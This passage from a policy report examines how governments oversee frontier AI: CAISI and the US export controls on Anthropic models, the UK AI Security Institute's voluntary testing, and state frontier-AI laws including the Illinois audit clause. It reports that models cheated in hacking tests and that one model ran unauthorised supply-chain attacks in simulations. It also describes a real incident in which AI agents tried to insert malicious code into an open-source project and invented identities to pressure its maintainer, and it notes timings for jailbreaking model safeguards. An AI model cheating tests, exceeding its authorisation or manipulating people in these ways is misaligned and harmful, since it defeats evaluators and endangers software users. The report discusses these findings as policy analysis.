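The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work and must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, which the May draft did not require. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected CAISI to play a meaningful part anyway, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking ability, but the order covers only that ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be a covered model unless it was also good at hacking. The order provides no new money.

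### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. It sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

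The Commerce Department did not publish its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover information as well as goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

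It is unclear what Anthropic was exporting. The model's weights are the clearest candidate, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary customers. It might also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Instructions for a cyberattack might also count as controlled technology, but a ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop the model from giving such instructions. The department could also treat any use of the model from abroad as an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered software that foreigners use over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to some remote access. Rozenshtein still considered the legal theory plausible on its face, and stronger than the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a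 supply-chain risk.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government knew of them before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

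CAISI's staff are well qualified to settle this kind of dispute. They seem to have tested the model only days before Anthropic withdrew it, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer's account suggests the tests had little influence on the decision. Transformer's earlier article, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

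The Commerce Department issued the order, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president. They included Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The officials reported to have joined the first discussions also included the national cyber director and the head of export controls, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday.

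Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Lutnick lifted the controls four days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Both models were available again on 1 July.

Chatham House notes that the ban had covered cyber defenders in partner countries. On its face, it also covered the British government's testers at AISI, who had found several of the vulnerabilities listed in the two models' system card. The card lists none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws in confidence, but outsiders have little besides the card to judge it by.

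The European Commission would have needed a preliminary finding against the company before using its emergency powers in this way. In the American case, Anthropic had no published finding to contest.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

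Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Officials had removed one company's models from the market. After seeing this, another company accepted a request to delay its own launch and waited for approval. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework required by the June order and declined to publish it. The government was therefore deciding what standard models had to meet, who got early access and when the public could use them, without a statute from Congress.

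When Conner (2026) returned to the argument in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered and who had access to it. A developer that wants to comply early therefore has to ask officials what the rules are.

People with quite different politics agree with him. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement that the June order had created an involuntary approval system. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reported that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, had said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

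The description is fair, although the evidence comes from only two releases and OpenAI did agree to the request. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability, whereas an ordinary licensing system applies the same rule to everyone. But Michael's remark makes it hard to call cooperation voluntary. A company has to guess which requests it can safely refuse, and a favourable CAISI test would not necessarily protect it.

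Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the lack of rules and safeguards. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment showed it to be unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. The government used such a power in June without the assessment or the protection.

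### Unpublished tests and the move towards the White House

In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter that his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helps American businesses avoid unsafe products. In August Congress began asking why publication had stopped. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

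CAISI has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker. That would justify redactions, but it is a weak reason to stop publishing altogether. The halt also makes private evaluators' reports harder to check. Previously, if CAISI had published a report on the same model, readers could compare the two, and a large difference would be a reason to examine both more closely.

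The White House has been taking more direct charge of CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to where decisions were made. The Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, cited two former officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

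Defenders of the change say it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because in June CAISI had test results but little influence on the people making the decision. Critics worry that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but outsiders would struggle to detect it while CAISI publishes nothing. The administration has not said how it will monitor the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September, so it is unclear whether CAISI will have a role.

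### The bill to put CAISI in statute

No statute currently sets out CAISI's duties. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would set them out in law and rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The draft text of 16 June (US House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026) would keep testing voluntary and expressly deny the director any regulatory or enforcement power. It would also give CAISI a place in White House discussions of AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

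The draft protects CAISI's independence less strongly. The director "may" publish evaluations, but the Commerce Department appoints the director, so a future administration could probably still discourage publication. The law would also expire after five years. CAISI could hire at most 15 experts on special pay, up to the vice president's salary.

Another clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using what a developer tells CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. This would give companies less reason to hide problems from CAISI. But if CAISI's testers learned that a developer had misled the public about a dangerous model, they could not pass the developer's information to a regulator to act on. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can use what it learns from a test to order changes to the model.

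The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, less than the $27 million the president requested for 2027, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte has said that CAISI will need closer to $100 million. According to the House Science Committee, he offered an amendment for that amount and another to let CAISI hire enough technical experts, then withdrew both. He said it was too early to know exactly what CAISI needed. Transformer reports that a House procedural rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Roll Call (2026) reports that the chairman, Brian Babin, told members he supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

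| Funding for CAISI | Amount a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | Enacted |
| Appropriation plus the technology loan | About $15 million | Loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Passed by committee |
| Institute for Progress, limited centre | $26 million | Estimate |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Requested |
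| Institute for Progress, fully equipped centre | $84 million | Estimate |
| Obernolte's view of the eventual need | Close to $100 million | Amendment withdrawn |

The limited centre described by the Institute for Progress would run basic tests for the most serious risks but have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The institute's larger estimate covers all the work that the administration's own AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI. The think tank favours more funding, but it publishes its calculations, and Obernolte's figure is fairly close. The president's request also predates the release of Mythos.

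The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, the latest step listed in the American Institute of Physics' *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill mentions a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Obernolte has also co-written a separate draft that would have CAISI license private auditors.

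### Is a voluntary body enough?

The best argument for a voluntary body is that developers may tell it more. Without the threat of fines, CAISI has tested unreleased models with their safeguards removed. A company that expected those results to be used against it might provide only what its lawyers approved. Voluntary tests are also easier to update than tests written into law.

In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that compulsory vetting would sooner or later become a tool of political power. It proposed that developers instead voluntarily share important new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. A month later the government was using export controls against Anthropic, which it was already fighting in court. This supports the institute's fear but weakens the case for its remedy, because Anthropic already had a voluntary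 agreement with CAISI and the agreement did not prevent the controls.

Voluntary testing also lets developers with something to hide opt out. The Congressional Research Service warned that the June order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and CAISI has no way to find out what it missed.

The events of June show that the government may act against a model whether or not its testers have any authority, but not that CAISI itself should have the power to block models. Its staff might lose some of the developers' trust if it had that power, and a body whose director can be removed after four days would be a poor choice to hold it. Congress could leave CAISI as a technical body but require officials to obtain its written assessment before restricting a model, and to publish as much of the assessment as is safe. With such a rule in place, Anthropic and the Commerce Department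 would at least have been arguing about the same evidence.

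## The UK AI Security Institute, a large testing body that relies on consent

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar voluntary testing to CAISI, with several times the funding and staff. It needs the developer's consent to test a model. Because most of the models it tests are American, it sometimes needs the White House's consent too, as it did in September 2026.

### Budget, staff and computing power

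The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers. By mid-2026 its website listed more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million per financial year. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), again put the staff number at over a hundred in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October.

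The government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. At the current rate of spending, that would last a little over three and a half years. CAISI, by contrast, depends on Congress for funding each year. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised AISI another £120 million, but its announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), didn't say what period the money would cover. If spread over three years, it would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 percent.

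AISI's researchers study whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether safeguards work, and whether people could keep control of a model that pursued its own aims. Its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI also has priority access to government computing power worth more than £1.5 billion. It probably has the best skills and equipment of any public body in the field.

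### Testing by agreement

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute. AISI has since added partnerships with individual companies, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

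A developer that takes part gets free testing by experts. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that his team usually shares the problems it finds with the company, which tries to fix them and reports back.

A developer that declines testing faces no penalty, and the public may never find out. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name developers that did not submit their models for testing before release. Naming them would be about the easiest sanction for a voluntary scheme to impose. But when a parliamentary question in January 2026 asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3, Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary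 on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So if AISI has published nothing about a model, a customer can't tell whether the developer refused the test or AISI kept the results private.

### What AISI has found

AISI's best-known results concern hacking. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to News Times. AISI reported that Mythos did much better than earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

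AISI also measures how long its own experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. By December 2025 they had found a way past every system they tested, but finding a universal jailbreak, which works against a model's safety rules in general, had gone from taking minutes to taking several hours over successive models (Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). In May 2026 Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Most attackers are less skilled than his team, so the safeguards probably stop many of them, but they probably wouldn't stop an attacker who is both capable and patient.

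The developers' 2026 system cards support AISI's reputation. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, like Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found, as Transformer reported. This is useful evidence because a company has little reason to publicize flaws that an outsider discovered. The cards show that AISI finds real problems, but they are little help in estimating how many it misses.

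In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all its tests of hacking ability, for example by doing things the rules prohibited. A tester who overlooks the cheating may credit a model with a skill it doesn't have. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that the victims rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had tested Astra before its release but published this result afterwards, and it could not have ordered OpenAI to act on the result at either point.

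AISI has also had an accident. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that during routine tests in late July, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that AISI found no resulting harm. AISI disclosed the incident within about a week, tightened its security and later published an investigation of what Mythos 5 had done.

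AISI has been reasonably candid, but it decided for itself what to disclose. Britain has no AI regulator that could inspect a testing body's containment, so the job falls mainly to ministers and Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained that AISI had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away.

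### The White House asks developers to wait

In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic had said that only some American organisations had access to it. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

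A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos in April and later to GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished testing both models first.

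Britain could only ask for access. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the US government for the access and added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not list all the models, so it was unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1.

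A British law might not have helped much in this case. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. And if British law required an American developer to share a model that the US government had ordered it to withhold, the developer would very likely obey the US government. A statute would work better against a company that sells its model in Britain but doesn't want AISI to test it.

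### The bill that has not arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to legislate for frontier AI, and won that year's election. In its reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the new government said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and would give AISI a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

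The statutory footing would have made AISI harder to abolish. In the reply, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the government said the aim was to strengthen AISI's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers. It didn't describe the footing as a power to demand models. The separate binding rules might have required companies to submit models for testing. The government never introduced a bill, so nobody can say which body would have enforced those rules or what penalties it could have imposed.

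Ministers have since treated legislation as a fallback. After the summer's incidents, Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation if it became the right way to ensure testing before release (IT Pro's *Reports*). In September the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress towards one under Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July.

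The only bill directly aimed at frontier AI comes from a backbencher, Alex Sobel, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system able to cause serious damage to national security by displacing or circumventing human authorities. It would also have the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" that developers might use to build such a system, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains. The bill lacks government support, and bills of this kind rarely become law without it.

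The government is instead working through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. In October Narayan proposed amendments on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked. These operators could report the damage but would know little about why the model had caused it.

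On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, which Britain chairs next year, to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. For now, he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also created a cabinet committee on AI but announced no power for AISI to test a model without the developer's consent.

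### Professional standards for private evaluators

The British government treats private testing separately from AISI's work. Narayan has told Parliament that the government's approach has three parts: AISI, a wider "AI assurance" sector and regulation at the point of use (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). AI assurance means checking and vouching for AI systems, including ordinary business software that has little to do with frontier models. In its 2025 roadmap for trusted third-party assurance, the government chose professional standards over licensing.

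Under licensing, a firm needs permission to work and can lose it. Professional standards set out what a competent assessor should know and how they should behave, and clients decide how much weight to give those standards. Relying on standards instead of licensing avoids writing today's immature methods into a licence, but a developer can still hire a lenient evaluator, and no public body can bar that evaluator from the market.

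AISI could probably spot such an evaluator, but supervising evaluators isn't its job. It publishes free testing tools that outside researchers use, and it has done joint research with Irregular, the company involved in Anthropic's summer break-ins. If AISI ever had to judge Irregular's work, it would first have to address that relationship.

### How far skill and trust can go

The main argument for the British approach is the access AISI has obtained. It had access to Mythos in April, four months before the European Commission could compel any company to provide it, and published results within a week. It has also run test attacks on the internal systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own models. A regulator demanding the same access might spend months arguing with the companies' lawyers. AISI's findings also reach people who can use them. Its chief technology officer, Jade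 Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer judged it to have more influence within government than CAISI does.

There is little sign that AISI goes easy on developers to keep their goodwill. It published the unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, while its access to OpenAI's next models was in doubt. The wider government has more to lose from a quarrel with developers. When the Treasury announced £120 million for AISI, it also welcomed up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Onwurah to Narayan, questioned why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior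 role at Anthropic.

Still, because AISI relies on trust, it sees only what developers are willing to show, and that may become a smaller share of what matters. In its 30 November letter to Burnham, as summarised by Inc. Russia, AISI warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. It added that developers set their own acceptable level of risk, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to it. AISI plans to publish draft standards on monitoring and risk management, but these will also be voluntary.

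In his October speech, Narayan compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison also weakens his case, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills. Britain has built up AISI's expertise but has not given it a legal right to access developers' models. Without a new law, the government could at least name the developers that refuse AISI access, as MPs asked in 2024. Ministers may worry that a named company would withhold its next model too.

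## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI ahead of Congress and the British Parliament. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028 Illinois will also make the largest developers hire an outside auditor every year, which no other state requires. Attorneys general, two emergency agencies and a financial regulator are responsible for enforcement, and most seem to be starting with little expertise in testing AI models.

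### One pattern in three states

The three laws have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. They cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the risks they assessed and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. These summaries could show the state some of the internal use that worries AISI.

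Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Illinois gives them 72 hours, and so will New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The laws are much less demanding about the quality of a framework. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. In Illinois, a framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties. A developer that makes detailed promises is therefore more exposed to penalties for breaking them than one that promises very little.

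### The enforcers and their staff

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Who seeks the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
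| Staff for this law | Eight, by a 2025 estimate | Unclear | Unclear |
| Source of money | State's general budget | Unclear | Fees from large developers |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

California has the clearest staffing and cost estimates. Its Justice Department, which the attorney general runs, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The staff would be attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with some outside consultants. Any expertise in judging biological uplift studies would probably come from the consultants. The department also said it could not carry out the law without new funding.

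The estimate may be out of date. It first appeared with the July 2025 version of the bill, under which the attorney general would have received the incident reports. Amendments in September made the Office of Emergency Services the recipient instead, but the final analysis repeated the Justice Department's figures and included no estimate for the emergency office.

The governor's budget gave that office 1,914 positions for 2026–27, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), but most of them are in grants, emergency management and public safety communications. The office also oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff could presumably understand a report about hacking. The Justice Department has 6,093 positions and a cybercrime section. Some legislators evidently thought the department needed more AI expertise, because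 another 2025 bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025), would require it to build an in-house programme.

New York's new office reports to the superintendent of financial services and can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The reports it will receive include quarterly summaries of internal risks, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The division of enforcement is less clear. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) said the office would handle oversight and the attorney general would handle enforcement, but it was published before the governor signed amendments in March. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI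 Developers* (2026) says the amended Act also gives the Department of Financial Services broad enforcement authority. The two accounts could both be right if the department enforces the filing requirements and the attorney general sues over other violations, which is roughly how Illinois divides enforcement.

The power to make rules could matter a lot. New York might, for example, use it to require developers to report how many days outside evaluators had to test a model and what access they got. The state's financial regulator also has long experience examining reluctant companies, though these are banks and insurers.

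The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the state an unusual source of money for oversight. It requires the Illinois Emergency Management Agency to charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering the law, with each paying a pro rata share. CAISI has no comparable source of funding. The Agency estimates the cost itself, and the Act sets no ceiling. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of a technical employee at $350,000 a year, so ten specialists would cost $3.5 million. If seven developers split that equally, each would pay $500,000, or at most 0.1 percent of its revenue. But the Act mostly requires the Agency to collect and review reports, so a developer could object to paying for staff who rerun its tests.

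### The audit clause in Illinois

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Section 10(d) contains the audit duty, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither state has an equivalent.

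A large frontier developer must "retain a third party" each year to audit its compliance with section 10, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting is in section 15, so a company could pass the audit despite failing to report a serious accident.

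The developer chooses and pays the auditor without needing state approval, and can change auditors every year. The developer cannot make the payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who know about the safety of frontier models. Read literally, a large accounting firm that once hired a specialist but no longer has one could qualify. The clause doesn't require any such specialist to work on the audit. It also doesn't specify who judges the auditor's competence, so in practice the developer decides.

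To be financially independent, neither party may have "a financial interest" in the other, a phrase the Act doesn't define. The phrase clearly covers owning shares, but it is less clear whether it covers consultancy fees or the free use of models that METR gets from developers. The clause also sets no cooling-off period, so it allows the lead auditor's staff to have worked for the developer the year before, although the audit report has to disclose conflicts of interest.

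The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. This is better access than most outsiders have had, but the clause doesn't mention staff interviews or the model itself. An auditor could argue that testing the model is reasonably necessary to check a claim about it, and the developer could reply that a model isn't "material" and that the audit concerns compliance.

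In return for access, the developer can impose security rules that require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and stop the auditor from keeping or removing anything. Some limits are sensible because much of this material would help a thief or a rival. But a second reviewer needs the auditor's notes and copies to check the audit. If a developer used all these rights, its auditor could have almost nothing to support its signed opinion.

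The finished report has to cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and recommendations for improvement;
- the developer's internal controls, in detail, including whether it has given senior people real responsibility for them;
- the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them;
- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed.

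The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results. These are good requirements, especially the one on methods, which lets readers tell whether the auditor examined test records or read a summary of them.

### What reaches the state

The developer receives the full report and must keep it for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years. Within 30 days it publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the Agency and the attorney general. If either asks for access to the report, the developer must provide it, again with redactions. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

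The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them, so its drafters seem to have expected that it sometimes would, perhaps through a lawsuit. But no clause requires the developer or the auditor to hand them over. Illinois doesn't license auditors or inspect their work either.

The Act protects whistleblowers on the developer's safety staff, but not the auditor's employees. An auditor could report a critical safety incident through the channel that the Agency must open to the public, but doing so might breach a confidentiality agreement. A danger that has not yet caused harm may also not qualify as a critical safety incident.

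### Auditing standards that nobody has written

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a specific set of rules that the accountants' professional body writes for audits of private companies' financial statements. They require an auditor to be independent, plan the work, remain sceptical, gather enough evidence and document it. An AI auditor could do all of this, as far as the developer's limits on note-taking allow.

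The accounting rules would not help an auditor with the hard part, which is judging how many days of testing it takes to rule out a dangerous ability and whether the testers worked hard enough to draw out a model's best performance. In Illinois, the auditor compares a developer's conduct with a framework that the developer wrote, whereas a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting principles that somebody else wrote.

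"Best practices" could include voluntary standards made for AI, such as AEF-1. A court might accept these as evidence of good practice, but so few organisations do this work that it would be hard to call anything generally accepted. The phrase is more likely to come to mean whatever the first few auditors do in 2028. Thorough audits would make less rigorous later ones look inadequate, but if the first audits are quick document reviews, a developer can cite them as the norm.

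The Act gives the Agency no express power to write rules defining the phrase, and it bars private lawsuits over violations. A court will therefore consider what the phrase means only if the attorney general brings a case about a bad audit, and the office would first have to recognise that the audit was bad.

### An auditor passes a weak framework

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has enough revenue to count as large. Its framework promises extra safeguards against biological misuse if a model scores above 95 percent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge. Specialists would consider this threshold too high, because a model that scores 85 might still give a novice dangerous help. Tarn 4 scores 90, so Tarn publishes the score and releases the model without the extra safeguards. The auditor reads the framework, checks the score sheet and certifies that Tarn substantially complied.

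The auditor is right. Tarn described its approach and followed it, which is all the Act requires. The framework is public, so Illinois could easily discover the weakness if the Agency had someone who knew what a good threshold looks like. That person could write about it in the Agency's annual report, which may recommend changes to the law. But the state could not punish anyone unless Tarn had claimed that the threshold kept the risk low. Even then, the Act excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and Tarn's lawyers would cite the clean audit as evidence of both.

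Suppose the framework also promised an uplift study with fifty volunteers, and Tarn stopped after ten. The auditor, working from documents at Tarn's offices, saw a summary of the study and never asked for the records. This time Tarn has broken the law by failing to follow its own framework. The audit report should describe what the auditor reviewed, so an expert reader might notice that the records are missing, unless Tarn has redacted the passage. The Agency has no power under the Act to demand the records or question the auditor. It is more likely to learn that the study was cut short from a Tarn employee, from another evaluator with conflicting results, or after someone has misused the model.

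If Illinois found out, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million from Tarn for a first violation, which is less than one day's sales for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. The attorney general could also argue that such a poor review was not the audit the Act requires, and that Tarn had therefore committed a further violation. The Act contains no penalty for the auditor. Tarn could refuse to hire the same firm again, but it would have no reason to if it wanted a clean report.

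California considered a partial answer to this problem. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030 and had the auditor, rather than the developer, send a summary to the attorney general. It would also have let the attorney general sue auditors for up to $10,000 per violation. That is a small sum for a firm with a frontier developer as a client, though the damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit would probably hurt it more. The final bill includes none of these provisions.

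### Industry's view

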